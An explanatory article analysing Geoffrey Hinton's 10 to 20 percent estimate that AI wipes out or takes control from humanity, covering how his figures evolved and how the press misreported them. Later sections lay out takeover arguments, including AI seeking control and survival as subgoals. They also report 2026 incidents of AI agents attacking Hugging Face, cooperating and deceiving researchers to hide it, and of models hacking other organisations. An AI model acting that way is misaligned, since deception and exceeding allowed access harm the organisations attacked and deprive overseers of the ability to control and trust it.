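# Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction

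## Who Geoffrey Hinton is and what kind of number this is

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence, estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity or take control from it. He has repeated that range in interviews since 2024. Many people outside the field may have first heard it in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on the social network X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Some readers thought his estimate was a blunder, and others thought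 it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Axios pointed out that influential people in AI had been talking this way for years, and cited Hinton first.

Hinton fears that companies will build AI systems more capable than people, and that people will then be unable to stop these systems from pursuing their goals. The goals need not be hostile. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's view that a system much smarter than its makers would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

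### Hinton's career

Hinton was born in London in 1947. He earned a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and then a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. He wanted to know how the brain learns, and he worked on artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of these connections until the network's outputs improve, so nobody writes down the rules it follows.

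In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularised the best-known procedure of this kind, backpropagation. It calculates how much each connection contributed to the network's error, then changes every connection slightly to reduce that error. Others had proposed versions of the idea earlier, and Hinton credits Rumelhart with it in their collaboration. For years afterwards, most computer scientists doubted that the approach would ever achieve much. Opinion shifted after 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that won a major contest in recognising objects in photographs. Google paid $44 million for the small company the three had set up, and Hinton divided the next ten years between Google and the University of Toronto.

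The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun its 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on neural networks. Despite their long experience in the field, the three disagree about the danger of AI. Bengio has said he would be happier if someone could argue him out of his worry, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies a book arguing that the risk is high. LeCun thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

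Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) describes the move as an escape from corporate constraints that might have limited his warnings. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him and the physicist John Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (*Press release*, 2024).

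### What a probability can mean for something that has never happened

Some percentages are frequencies, found by counting. When a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 2 percent death rate, someone has gone through the records of a few thousand such operations and divided the deaths by the total. Anyone with access to those records can check the figure.

AI has never wiped out humanity or taken control from it, and there is no set of similar cases from which to calculate a rate. Hinton's range is therefore a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. A lawyer gives one when she tells a client that a case has a 70 percent chance of success, even though it will come to court only once. She may know how similar cases ended, but she has to judge what they imply for this one. With AI there is much less evidence to start from, so the estimate depends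 almost entirely on judgement.

Subjective probabilities still have to obey the rules of probability. A person who gives extinction a 15 percent chance must give survival an 85 percent chance, and cannot consider extinction by an engineered virus more likely than extinction by any cause. When new evidence arrives, a person following Bayes' theorem updates the odds of one explanation over another by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

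Hinton gave a comic example of this in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded for the Nobel Prize's website in December 2024. He recalled half suspecting for a couple of days that he had dreamt the call from Sweden. He put the chance that someone who is "really a psychologist" would win the physics prize at one in two million, and the chance that he would win it in a dream at one in two. He concluded that a dream was a million times more likely than reality.

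The division is correct, but the joke works because Hinton left out the other half of Bayes' theorem, the odds he would have given on being asleep before he considered the prize. Someone who begins by thinking it ten million to one that he is awake should still think it ten to one after the call. Hinton also made up both of the numbers he did use, so his result is a guess even though the arithmetic is exact. The same is true of any estimate of AI risk calculated from guessed inputs.

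A single outcome shows almost nothing about whether a subjective probability was a good one. If a forecaster gives rain a 10 percent chance and it rains, her forecast may still have been sensible, since it should rain on about one in ten such days. One outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent.

We can test a weather forecaster's calibration, which is how closely her percentages match what happens over many forecasts. If she is well calibrated and says 10 percent on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, though luck will commonly move that count by three or so either way. If it rained on twenty, she should probably have been saying 20 percent. So even telling a good "10 percent" from a good "20 percent" takes something like a hundred forecasts with known results.

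We can't check a forecast of human extinction against repeated trials, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose Alice gives extinction by 2050 a 15 percent chance, Bob gives it 1 percent, and humanity survives. Alice gave survival an 85 percent chance and Bob gave it 99 percent, so the evidence favours Bob by 99 to 85, or about 1.16 to 1, which should hardly change the mind of anyone who already had a view. We can test both of them on questions with nearer deadlines, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, but a good record on those is only indirect evidence of good judgement about extinction.

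Philosophers and economists often measure subjective probabilities with bets instead. If Alice would pay at most 15 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 15 percent. This fails for extinction, because a ticket that pays out when everybody is dead is worth nothing to its holder, however likely extinction is. *how to define p doom and why it matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from that difficulty, though its author still thinks that a careful definition is possible and that the number is useful.

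Another online essay, *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this*, makes the usual objection that intuition is too coarse for percentages and fits better with the phrases American courts use for standards of proof, such as "more likely than not" or "some evidence". The objection has some merit, but "some evidence" could cover anything from 1 to 40 percent, and people would plan very differently for the two ends. A wide range of percentages at least shows roughly where the speaker stands. Inside an AI laboratory, as Axios notes, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people elsewhere hear the sort of failure rate that would ground an airliner. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess", which presumably applies to his own estimate too.

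### P(doom) and the terms that go with it

Mathematicians write P(X) for the probability of X. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "P(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong. The term caught on among the forum's regulars, who liked to attach numbers to their beliefs, and among AI researchers. Crouse (2025) writes in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* that it was "once considered a dark joke". Journalists took up the term after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and well-known scientists began to warn about AI.

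P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI leading to human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. According to Axios, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his at 99.99 percent.

Two people can quote the same P(doom) and mean different things by it. Isaac King's January 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several readings: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the same chance over 80 to 200 years, the chance that people die soon after someone builds an AI as capable as humans, and the chance that they die soon after someone builds one far more capable. The last two are conditional probabilities because they assume that the AI gets built. Say Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds such a system by 2040, a 20 percent chance of doom by then if they do, and no danger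 from AI otherwise. She can truthfully report 20 percent under the conditional reading or 10 percent (half of 20) under the unconditional one. King would drop the term altogether. Stating the outcome, the period and the condition would be a less drastic way to fix the same problem, although few people do so in an interview.

Hinton has applied his 10 to 20 percent range to AI takeover as well as to human extinction. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him, from an April 2025 interview, giving a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". Extinction means that all humans die, for example from an engineered virus. Takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. If AI systems ran the armies and the power grids and nobody could switch them off, that would be a takeover even if people lived on in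 comfort.

Human extinction and AI takeover can each happen without the other. AI could take over and leave people alive, and a human with an AI-designed virus could kill everyone without any AI being in charge. The LessWrong post *taboo p doom* argues for giving them separate probabilities, because they plausibly need different measures to prevent them and because one should start from different expectations about each. A commenter on the post added that "the probability of doom" ought to mean the chance that the bad outcome happens, but that some people will hear it as the chance that we are already doomed and can do nothing about it. Hinton's calls for research and regulation make sense only with the first meaning.

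A time window is the period within which the outcome is supposed to happen. According to dig.watch's account of one public conversation, *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton gave a 20 percent probability of catastrophic harm to humanity within the next 20 years. The same probability over two centuries would be a far milder claim. A window counted from the present also needs updating as time passes. In his Nobel interview, Hinton discussed a different question, when AI smarter than people will arrive. He guessed at a 50 percent chance of it in between five and 20 years, then remembered that he had made the same guess a year earlier and changed it to "between four and 19 years". Repeating "five to 20" would have moved his forecast a year later without his noticing.

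The remaining two terms concern whose opinions go into a number. An independent impression is what a person would estimate from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered estimate is what the same person believes after also giving some weight to others' views. For example, a doctor might study a scan and think it 60 percent likely that the patient has a tumour, while three colleagues whose judgement she trusts as much as her own each think 20 percent. Her independent impression is 60 percent. If she gives all four opinions equal weight, her all-things-considered estimate is the average, 30 percent, and that is probably what she should tell the patient. She has found no mistake in her reading of the scan, but the lower estimate allows for the chance that she made one.

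The 10 to 20 percent figure is Hinton's all-things-considered estimate, which takes other people's opinions into account. Speaking only for himself in 2024, he said, "I actually think the risk is more than 50 percent."

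## From "not inconceivable" to "10 to 20 percent", March 2023 to December 2024

Hinton took more than a year to arrive at 10 to 20 percent. From March 2023, interviewers repeatedly asked him how likely AI was to destroy humanity. He declined to say, then said 50 percent, then 10 percent, then 10 to 20. When he repeated the range on BBC radio in December 2024, newspapers reported that he had raised his estimate. His exact words and the order of his statements make it doubtful that he had.

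### 2023: reluctance to give a number

CBS News published a long interview with Hinton on 25 March 2023, while he still worked at Google. Hinton told the interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take another 20 to 50 years, but that he now thought it might take 20 or less. Silva-Braga asked whether he shared the concern that such a system could be massively dangerous, since nobody knows what something so much smarter than people would do. "I do a bit," Hinton said. He then turned to politics, saying he was not confident that Vladimir Putin would use AI in ways that help people.

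Silva-Braga then asked Hinton what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether they could put a number on it. He called this the most pointed version of the question and told Hinton that he could laugh it off or refuse to answer.

"It's somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent," Hinton said, and laughed. Then he added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He said sensible people would try to develop AI so that this didn't happen, but that required everybody to be sensible, and the political system worried him.

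News articles soon quoted "not inconceivable" with little of its context, so a LessWrong user transcribed the whole passage in a post titled *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, and commented that the interview was not very strong evidence of what Hinton believed. That seems right, because "not inconceivable" excludes only a probability of zero. Someone who thought the chance was 1 percent could have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 60 percent, so Hinton's later numbers can't show whether his estimate had risen or fallen since the interview.

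His job may have made him more guarded. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the British magazine The Spectator, Lazarus (2023) quotes him on the "inevitable self-censorship" of people who work for an organisation, even one that never tells them what to say. But when the American public broadcaster PBS asked him a few days later what he could now say that he could not have said a few months before, he replied, "Not much, really" (*Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI*, 2023).

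Lazarus met Hinton at his home in north London on the day the New York Times broke the news that he was leaving Google, and asked how likely it was that AI could wipe out billions of people. "I don't want to give a number," Hinton said. When Lazarus pushed him, Hinton offered what he called a very sloppy summary of the mathematician Blaise Pascal. He said that someone who faces two alternatives and has very little understanding of what is going on "should say 50 per cent".

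Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference. It gives every alternative equal probability when a person has no reason to favour one over another, so the result depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets a half if the alternatives are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, but a third if a takeover that leaves people alive is counted separately, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Hinton's 50 percent therefore mainly meant that he didn't know, but it was still five times the figure that newspapers later described as his earlier estimate.

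In other interviews he expressed the same alarm without giving a percentage. He told Reuters that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk" (Fortune, 2023) and that the risk was close enough to justify working very hard on it right away. He told the radio programme As It Happens that an advanced intelligence could conceivably "just take over from us", which would mean "the end of people" (Goodyear, *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*).

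The PBS interview shows why he was reluctant. He defined the existential threat as the chance that AI systems become more intelligent than people and take control from them. Asked whether he was optimistic that humanity would rise to the challenge, he said it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He thought it possible that in a few hundred years there would be no people left, only digital intelligences. But he compared prediction to looking into fog, where a person sees clearly for 100 yards and sees nothing at 200, and he put the wall of fog at about five years. That view leaves little basis for a percentage over 20 or 30 years. He was still this uncertain in October, when he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that his main message was that "there's enormous uncertainty" about what happens next, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point'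 with AI*.

### Where the 10 percent came from

Reports since December 2024 treat 10 percent as Hinton's previous estimate but seldom mention when or where he gave it. His earliest known use of the figure in his own words was in February 2024, around the time he gave the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at Oxford.

The lecture itself is an unlikely source of the 10 percent figure. Hinton spoke at the Sheldonian Theatre on 19 February under the title "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" *Romanes Lecture* (2024), the University of Oxford's official account, quotes him as saying that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, "it is unlikely that we could stop it". *We might be doomed, but it's not a new idea* (Lofthouse, 2024), a longer account for Oxford's alumni, covers his warnings about fake videos, job losses, surveillance, autonomous weapons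 and deliberate pandemics, and his insistence that an AI takeover "is not science fiction". Neither account contains a percentage, and it would have been odd for both to leave out a 10 percent chance of the end of humanity.

He gave the number to a Financial Times columnist, who interviewed him before the lecture and wrote about him that week. Hinton had been describing the danger that people would use AI for bad purposes such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, and the danger that the models themselves might "evolve" in dangerous ways and come to seek control. He said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them "there's a 10 per cent chance these things will wipe out humanity" within 20 years, which he thought "would be a reasonable number".

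Hinton was describing what he would tell a government, which may not have been what he believed. In the same conversation he accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus on the danger, and he suggested that serious changes in policy would come only after they did. He also wanted 30 percent of AI researchers to work on safety, compared with about 1 percent at the time. If he hoped to persuade ministers, he had a reason to choose a figure that his colleagues wouldn't dismiss, and by "reasonable" he may have meant reasonable to those colleagues. Four months later, in a Q&A with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he gave 10 to 20 percent as an estimate that allowed for other people's opinions. If he was already making that allowance in February, which the column doesn't establish, then the 10 percent and the later range are the same kind of estimate.

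The columnist also summed up Hinton's answer to the question in the lecture's title as "almost certainly, yes". That is consistent with the 10 percent estimate, because digital intelligence could replace ours as the most capable kind on Earth without killing anyone, and it could take much longer than 20 years to do so.

Another version of the 10 percent was circulating within a fortnight. On 4 March 2024 The Spectator published Thomas's *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, which listed prominent people's estimates. Thomas had copied them from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. He listed Hinton's estimate as 10 percent and explained it as the chance of human extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. An early version of PauseAI's web page, *List of p(doom) values*, has nearly the same description.

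This differs from what Hinton told the Financial Times because it covers 30 years instead of 20 and applies only if governments leave AI unregulated. PauseAI may have taken it from another interview, or someone may have paraphrased him loosely. No original statement with that wording is known. If one exists, it could be older than the Financial Times column, in which case Hinton first said 10 percent somewhere else. He also discussed AI taking over on the BBC's Newsnight in May 2024, but both versions of the figure were already in print by then.

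PauseAI later changed the entry to describe Hinton's estimate as the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", which matches the Financial Times. PauseAI may have found a better source or replaced an old statement with a newer one. In a still later version, PauseAI noted that he had recently said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and that "earlier he mentioned 10%". These two answers are compatible, because an outcome can fail to be good without being extinction, so they don't show that Hinton raised his estimate from 10 percent to 50.

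### The exchange on the Today programme

Hinton's interview aired on Friday 27 December 2024 on Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. Today has guest editors between Christmas and New Year, and that day's was Sajid Javid, a former Conservative Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister). The BBC (2024) had announced in November that Javid would edit the 27 December programme, on the benefits and risks of AI, and that Dwayne Fields would edit the one on Boxing Day, 26 December. The Guardian's report of Hinton's appearance is also dated 27 December and names Javid as the guest editor.

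The exchange about the probability lasted only a few seconds. According to the Guardian, it began with a question about whether Hinton had changed his analysis of a potential AI apocalypse and the one-in-ten chance of it happening. The BBC therefore introduced the "one in ten" figure. Hinton had not brought up his February figure, and the question did not mention the range he had given in June.

"Not really, 10% to 20%," he answered, denying a change but giving a different number from the one in the question. The simplest explanation is that he regarded "one in ten" and "10 to 20 percent" as roughly the same estimate, since someone announcing a revision would be unlikely to begin with "not really".

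Javid noticed the higher number. "You're going up," he said.

Hinton replied, "If anything." The phrase usually indicates the direction of a possible change without confirming that there has been one. Hinton seems to have meant that if his estimate had moved, it had moved upward. He could have said yes if he had wanted to confirm that he was more worried than before.

Hinton explained that "we've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves before." He could think of only one example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he said evolution had put a lot of work into making that possible. Compared with advanced AI, he said, "We'll be three-year-olds."

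These reasons to worry were not new. Hinton had said on Lazarus in May 2023 that the mother and baby was the only example he knew, and that the mother is "wired so that she can't stand the baby crying". An argument he had been making for more than a year and a half can't explain why his estimate would have gone up since February.

Elsewhere in the interview he did say that AI was further along than he had expected it to be by then, which could have changed his mind. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted him as describing the pace of development as "very, very fast, much faster than I expected".

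### "Shortens odds"

The Guardian's headline was that the "Godfather of AI" had shortened the odds of the technology wiping out humanity over the next 30 years. In bookmaking, shortening the odds means judging an event more likely than before, for example by moving from 9 to 1 against (a 10 percent chance) to 4 to 1 against (a 20 percent chance). The headline therefore implied that Hinton had raised his estimate, although the report quoted him as saying "Not really".

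Other outlets repeated the claim along with the story. The Irish Examiner's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reprinted the headline and gave Hinton's previous estimate as a 10 percent chance of "a catastrophic outcome for humanity". That is a poor comparison for a new estimate of human extinction, because a catastrophe can leave most people alive. In the Financial Times, at least, Hinton was talking about humanity being wiped out both times.

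NDTV called the range "an increase from his earlier prediction" but in the next paragraph quoted Hinton as saying "Not really, 10% to 20%". It also turned Javid's remark into a question, so Hinton appeared to say "If anything" when asked whether the odds had increased. Hinton was in fact reacting to a comment by Javid, a politician who had just compared the two figures mentally, so the change makes his answer look more considered than it was.

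Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024), published by 30 December, left out "Not really". It reported that Hinton had "upped his previous prediction" from 10 percent to "as much as 20 percent", dropping the lower end of his new range, which was the same as his old estimate. Piroddi (2024), in *AI and the Endgame*, an essay on a personal website, went further and gave Hinton's warning as a 20 percent chance that AI could wipe us out within 30 years, followed by "Twenty percent!" Readers could not tell from that sentence that Hinton had started with 10 percent and said that little had changed.

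### Whether the estimate rose

The table sets out the answers that bear on the claim, with the outcome and the period as far as they are known.

| Date and occasion | Question | Hinton's answer | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | What are the chances of AI wiping out humanity? | "Not inconceivable" | Extinction | None |
| May 2023, interview with Lazarus | How likely is it that AI could wipe out billions of people? | 50 percent, as the answer of someone who understands very little | Billions of deaths in the question, the killing of humanity in the magazine's note on the answer | None |
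| February 2024, Financial Times | Unknown | 10 percent, as advice to governments | Humanity wiped out | 20 years |
| June 2024, METR session | How likely is the existential threat? | 10 to 20 percent with others' views included, more than 50 percent without | "Existential threat" | None |
| December 2024, Today | Has the one-in-ten estimate changed? | "Not really, 10% to 20%" | "Apocalypse" in the question, extinction in press reports | 30 years, in press reports |

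Hinton had already given the same range in the June session, six months before the broadcast, which is the main problem with the headlines. If he ever moved from 10 percent to 10 to 20 percent, he had done so by June. The Guardian compared his December answer with an older one and presented the difference as news. The BBC's question may have started from one in ten because the 10 percent figure had appeared in the Financial Times and The Spectator, while METR had put the June session on YouTube, where few newspaper readers would have seen it.

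Whether Hinton's estimate appears to have risen or fallen also depends on which earlier figure is used. The 10 to 20 percent range is far below the 50 percent he gave Lazarus. The Spectator itself printed 50 percent in May 2023 and 10 percent ten months later, and Thomas didn't remark on the drop. A newspaper that had found the Lazarus interview instead of the 10 percent could have reported in December that Hinton had lowered his estimate. That would also have been wrong, because he gave the 50 percent as an admission that he didn't know, while the later figures took other people's views into account.

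There is still a case that the increase was real. Hinton faintly agreed that his estimate had gone up, and he said that progress had surprised him. Faster progress can raise the probability of extinction within a fixed period even if AI is no more dangerous than before. Alice's unconditional 10 percent, for example, came from a 50 percent chance that someone builds a far more capable AI and a 20 percent chance of doom if they do. If a year of rapid progress raised the 50 percent to 75, her estimate would rise to 15 percent, the midpoint of Hinton's range.

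But Hinton's forecast of when such AI would arrive doesn't seem to have changed much during 2024. In his Nobel interview, also in December, he shortened his previous guess by only a year. His expectations had changed most before he gave any percentage. He told CBS in March 2023 that he had already brought his forecast forward, and Lofthouse also dates the shift in Hinton's view of the threat to 2023. So the surprise he expressed on Today may have been the same one he had been describing since he left Google.

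Bayes' theorem gives the amount of evidence that a real increase would require. The odds at 10 percent are 1 to 9, and at 15 percent they are 3 to 17, about 1.6 times as high. To move from 10 to 15 percent, Hinton would need to have seen something about 1.6 times as likely in a world where AI is going to wipe out humanity as in one where it isn't. To move from 10 to 20 percent, he would need evidence 2.25 times as likely. These ratios are small enough that a year of unexpected advances might provide the evidence. They are also small enough that someone estimating by feel could drift from 10 to 15 percent and back without learning anything.

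Different time windows complicate the comparison further. A steady yearly risk that adds up to 10 percent over 20 years adds up to 14.6 percent over 30, because the chance of surviving falls from 0.9 to 0.9 raised to the power of 1.5, or about 0.854. On that assumption, Hinton could have moved from the February figure to the middle of the December range without becoming more pessimistic. PauseAI's version of the 10 percent would suggest that he did become more pessimistic, because it already covered 30 years and applied only if AI went unregulated. If regulation would help, an estimate without that condition should have been lower than 10 percent. No two answers in the table are to the same question, so they can't establish that Hinton raised his estimate.

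The other reading is that he restated an old estimate more loosely. "One in ten" expresses a feeling as a round number, and "10 to 20 percent" is a slightly vaguer version that includes it. A builder who estimated a repair at "about a thousand" in February might say "one to two thousand" in December, and answer "not really" when asked whether the price had changed. His customer could fairly say that he was going up, since the upper figure had doubled, but the builder might not have discovered anything new about the roof.

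This reading fits the evidence better because it explains why Hinton first denied a change, why he then gave the same range as in June, and why he supported "If anything" with an argument from 2023. He may still have become somewhat more worried between February and June 2024; he was never asked to compare those two answers. The only evidence for a rise between June and December is "If anything", which he said in response to someone else's arithmetic.

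## The gut feeling behind the number

Hinton could treat "one in ten" and "10 to 20 percent" as much the same because he had not calculated either. When he gave the range on CBS in April 2025, he called it "just a wild guess", according to TechSpot. In June 2025 he told Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO that it was "just gut" (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). On Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, he said that "the number means nobody's got a clue what's going to happen". In his August 2026 remark to CNN about wild guesses, quoted by Axios, he added that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". Hinton's reason is that there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities, according to Scribner's (2026) summary in *Enough predictions*, an article about Jensen Huang's attack on the figure.

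Hinton has never set out the reasons for his estimate as one argument, but his remarks in several interviews fit together fairly well. He thinks that people who dismiss the danger and people who are sure of it are both too confident. He expects AI to become smarter than humans and to have motives for taking control. His reason for not worrying more is his hope that the people building AI can make it care about humans.

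### Between 1 and 99 percent

Before giving his own range on CBS, Hinton said the chance that AI would get much smarter than people and take control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". Fortune quotes him adding that pretty much all the experts could agree on that.

Hinton named to Bartlett two prominent people in the field whose positions he called extreme. One was LeCun, who once worked under him as a postdoctoral researcher and has put the risk below 0.01 percent. As Hinton summarised LeCun's view, people will always be in control because they build these systems and will build them to be obedient. The other was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has put the risk above 95 percent. Hinton said that if he had to bet, he would bet on something in between, but he didn't know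 where.

An extreme probability can be correct. For example, nobody should put the chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth next year at 10 percent. But Hinton objects that LeCun and Yudkowsky claim more knowledge than anyone has. In his view, people who say they know just what will happen are "talking nonsense". He made the same point on the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he said it would be silly to put the chance of extinction at only 1 percent, because nobody knows how to estimate it. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes him as calling 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate".

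How far ignorance counts against each man's view depends on whether takeover or survival requires more things to happen. A sceptic can argue that a takeover requires a long chain of events: somebody has to build the AI, it has to seek control, and it has to beat everyone who tries to stop it. If any of these fails, people stay in charge, so not knowing much about them is a reason to expect survival. Yudkowsky thinks survival requires many things to go right, starting with a method for giving a superhuman AI the right goals, which nobody has. Hinton's appeal to ignorance doesn't settle which of them is right. It is a good reason to avoid estimates of 99.9 percent or 0.1 percent, but a weaker reason to rule out 1 percent.

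Even if the bounds of 1 and 99 percent are both correct, they allow almost any estimate, including 3 percent and 70 percent. Someone with nothing else to go on would probably say 50 percent, which is the midpoint of the bounds and the answer Hinton gave Lazarus in 2023.

Averaging LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates doesn't give 10 to 20 percent either. The ordinary average of 0.01 percent and 95 percent is about 48 percent. But a statistician might prefer to average the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root. LeCun's odds are 1 to 9,999 and Yudkowsky's are 19 to 1. The square root of 19/9,999 is about 0.044, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 percent. The result therefore depends on the choice of averaging method, which has nothing to do with AI.

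### Why he thinks the risk is high

Hinton's fear depends on AI becoming much more intelligent than people. He told the founder of Sana AI in 2026 that he expected this, and added "that's my guess" (Fortune, 2026). Even the argument's starting point is therefore a judgement, though he has reasons for it.

One reason behind Hinton's estimate is the speed of progress. In 2023 he suggested comparing AI with what it had been five years earlier and projecting the difference forwards. Another is that digital systems learn from each other more efficiently than people do. He told Bartlett that people can only share what they have learned through sentences, and the listener's brain then has to work out how to change its connections. Two copies of the same artificial network can exchange the changes directly. Hinton said his view changed when he realised that this kind of advantage made digital intelligence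 far superior to biological intelligence.

Faster progress doesn't by itself imply much danger. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that recent advances had led him and his fellow Turing Award winners, Hinton and LeCun, to revise their estimates of when AI would match people's broad abilities, which researchers had thought was decades or even centuries away. LeCun still thinks the risk is tiny. The three disagree mainly about what happens after such AI arrives.

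Hinton expects AI that is smarter than people to be very hard to control. He usually argues that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and that the only exception is a baby controlling its mother. On CBS he compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be very sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, Hinton said he didn't believe people could keep control of AIs by "just outthinking them so they can't escape".

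These comparisons involve animals and people, which evolved to look after themselves and their offspring. Unlike mice, which had no say in what cats want, AI developers have some influence over their systems' goals, so the record of animals dominating less intelligent ones may be a poor guide. It still shows that people shouldn't count on staying in charge merely because they were there first.

A smarter AI also needs a reason to take control, and Hinton argues that subgoals provide one. These are the intermediate aims an AI works out for itself in order to achieve its goal, just as someone who wants to get to Australia acquires the subgoal of getting to an airport. More control makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and an AI can't make progress at all once it is switched off. So it may seek control and survival without anyone having asked it to.

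Ma reports that in September 2026 Hinton gave the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realise that people had asked for less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in.

The example is partly reassuring, since the misunderstanding disappears as the AI becomes more intelligent. Hinton's reply is that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it, and on this view the smart AI would spare people only if it did care. He said more intelligence might make people safer if AIs' main concern were human well-being, but at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

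He pointed to an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw. They learned to cooperate and deceived the human researchers to hide what they were doing. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Hinton expects AI to develop "more and more complex intentions" as it gets smarter. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, whom Egan interviewed at the same conference, thought the agents hadn't known they were cheating and were just trying to complete their goals. His explanation is close to the subgoals argument, because an agent with no notion of cheating can still break out of a test environment if this helps it finish the task.

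The incidents are better evidence than the tiger cub analogy. They count against the confident form of LeCun's view, since developers evidently can't yet build agents that reliably obey. They are much weaker evidence about whether developers will have learned to do so by the time an AI could overpower everyone, and they don't establish that an AI in control would kill people. Hinton said that a very benevolent superintelligent AI would push people aside only when its task required it.

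Hinton told the BBC that an AI wouldn't need to act in the physical world to do harm, because it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people" and could also carry out devastating cyberattacks. This answers the objection that a computer program can't do harm without a body. It doesn't support a higher probability, because an AI capable of these things would also need a goal that led it to do them.

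### Why he doesn't think it is higher

Taken alone, those arguments might lead to a figure well above 20 percent. Immediately after giving Bartlett the range, Hinton explained why his figure was lower, saying that "we're still making them" and that "we're pretty ingenious". He hoped that if enough smart people did enough research with enough resources, they would find a way to build AI that never wanted to harm anyone.

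Hinton's preferred idea is to give AI something like maternal instincts. On Keen's podcast, he argued that trying to keep AI submissive would fail once it was smarter than people, so developers should try to make it care about people as strongly as mothers care about their babies. He repeated the idea in Las Vegas, where he said that people "might be able to do that because we're still in control".

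Hinton therefore uses the baby and its mother as evidence on both sides. Such cases are rare, which is a reason to expect AI to take over, but the fact that one exists is a reason to think a weaker party can be safe with a stronger one. The human example only shows that this is possible, though. Evolution produced it over a very long time by favouring the offspring of mothers who cared, and AI companies can't train a system through generations of failed takeovers. They would need a way to check that a system really cared before it became powerful enough for a mistake to be permanent.

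Hinton also doubts that people will make the effort. He told Bartlett that big companies have to maximise their profits, that the European rules on AI exempt military uses, and that AI is good for too many things for anyone to stop its development. On CBS he complained that the companies were lobbying for even less regulation. His reason for optimism depends on "enough" research, but most of what he says about companies and governments suggests there won't be enough.

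Other people reject the idea of AI as a powerful being that needs to love its makers. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who appeared on the Las Vegas panel with Hinton, called AI a tool and said that every tool is a double-edged sword, harmful if people don't wield it properly. A tool has no aims of its own, so if she is right, the danger comes from its users and maternal instincts are irrelevant. Her description fits agents that hide their behaviour from researchers less well than it fits a system that only answers questions.

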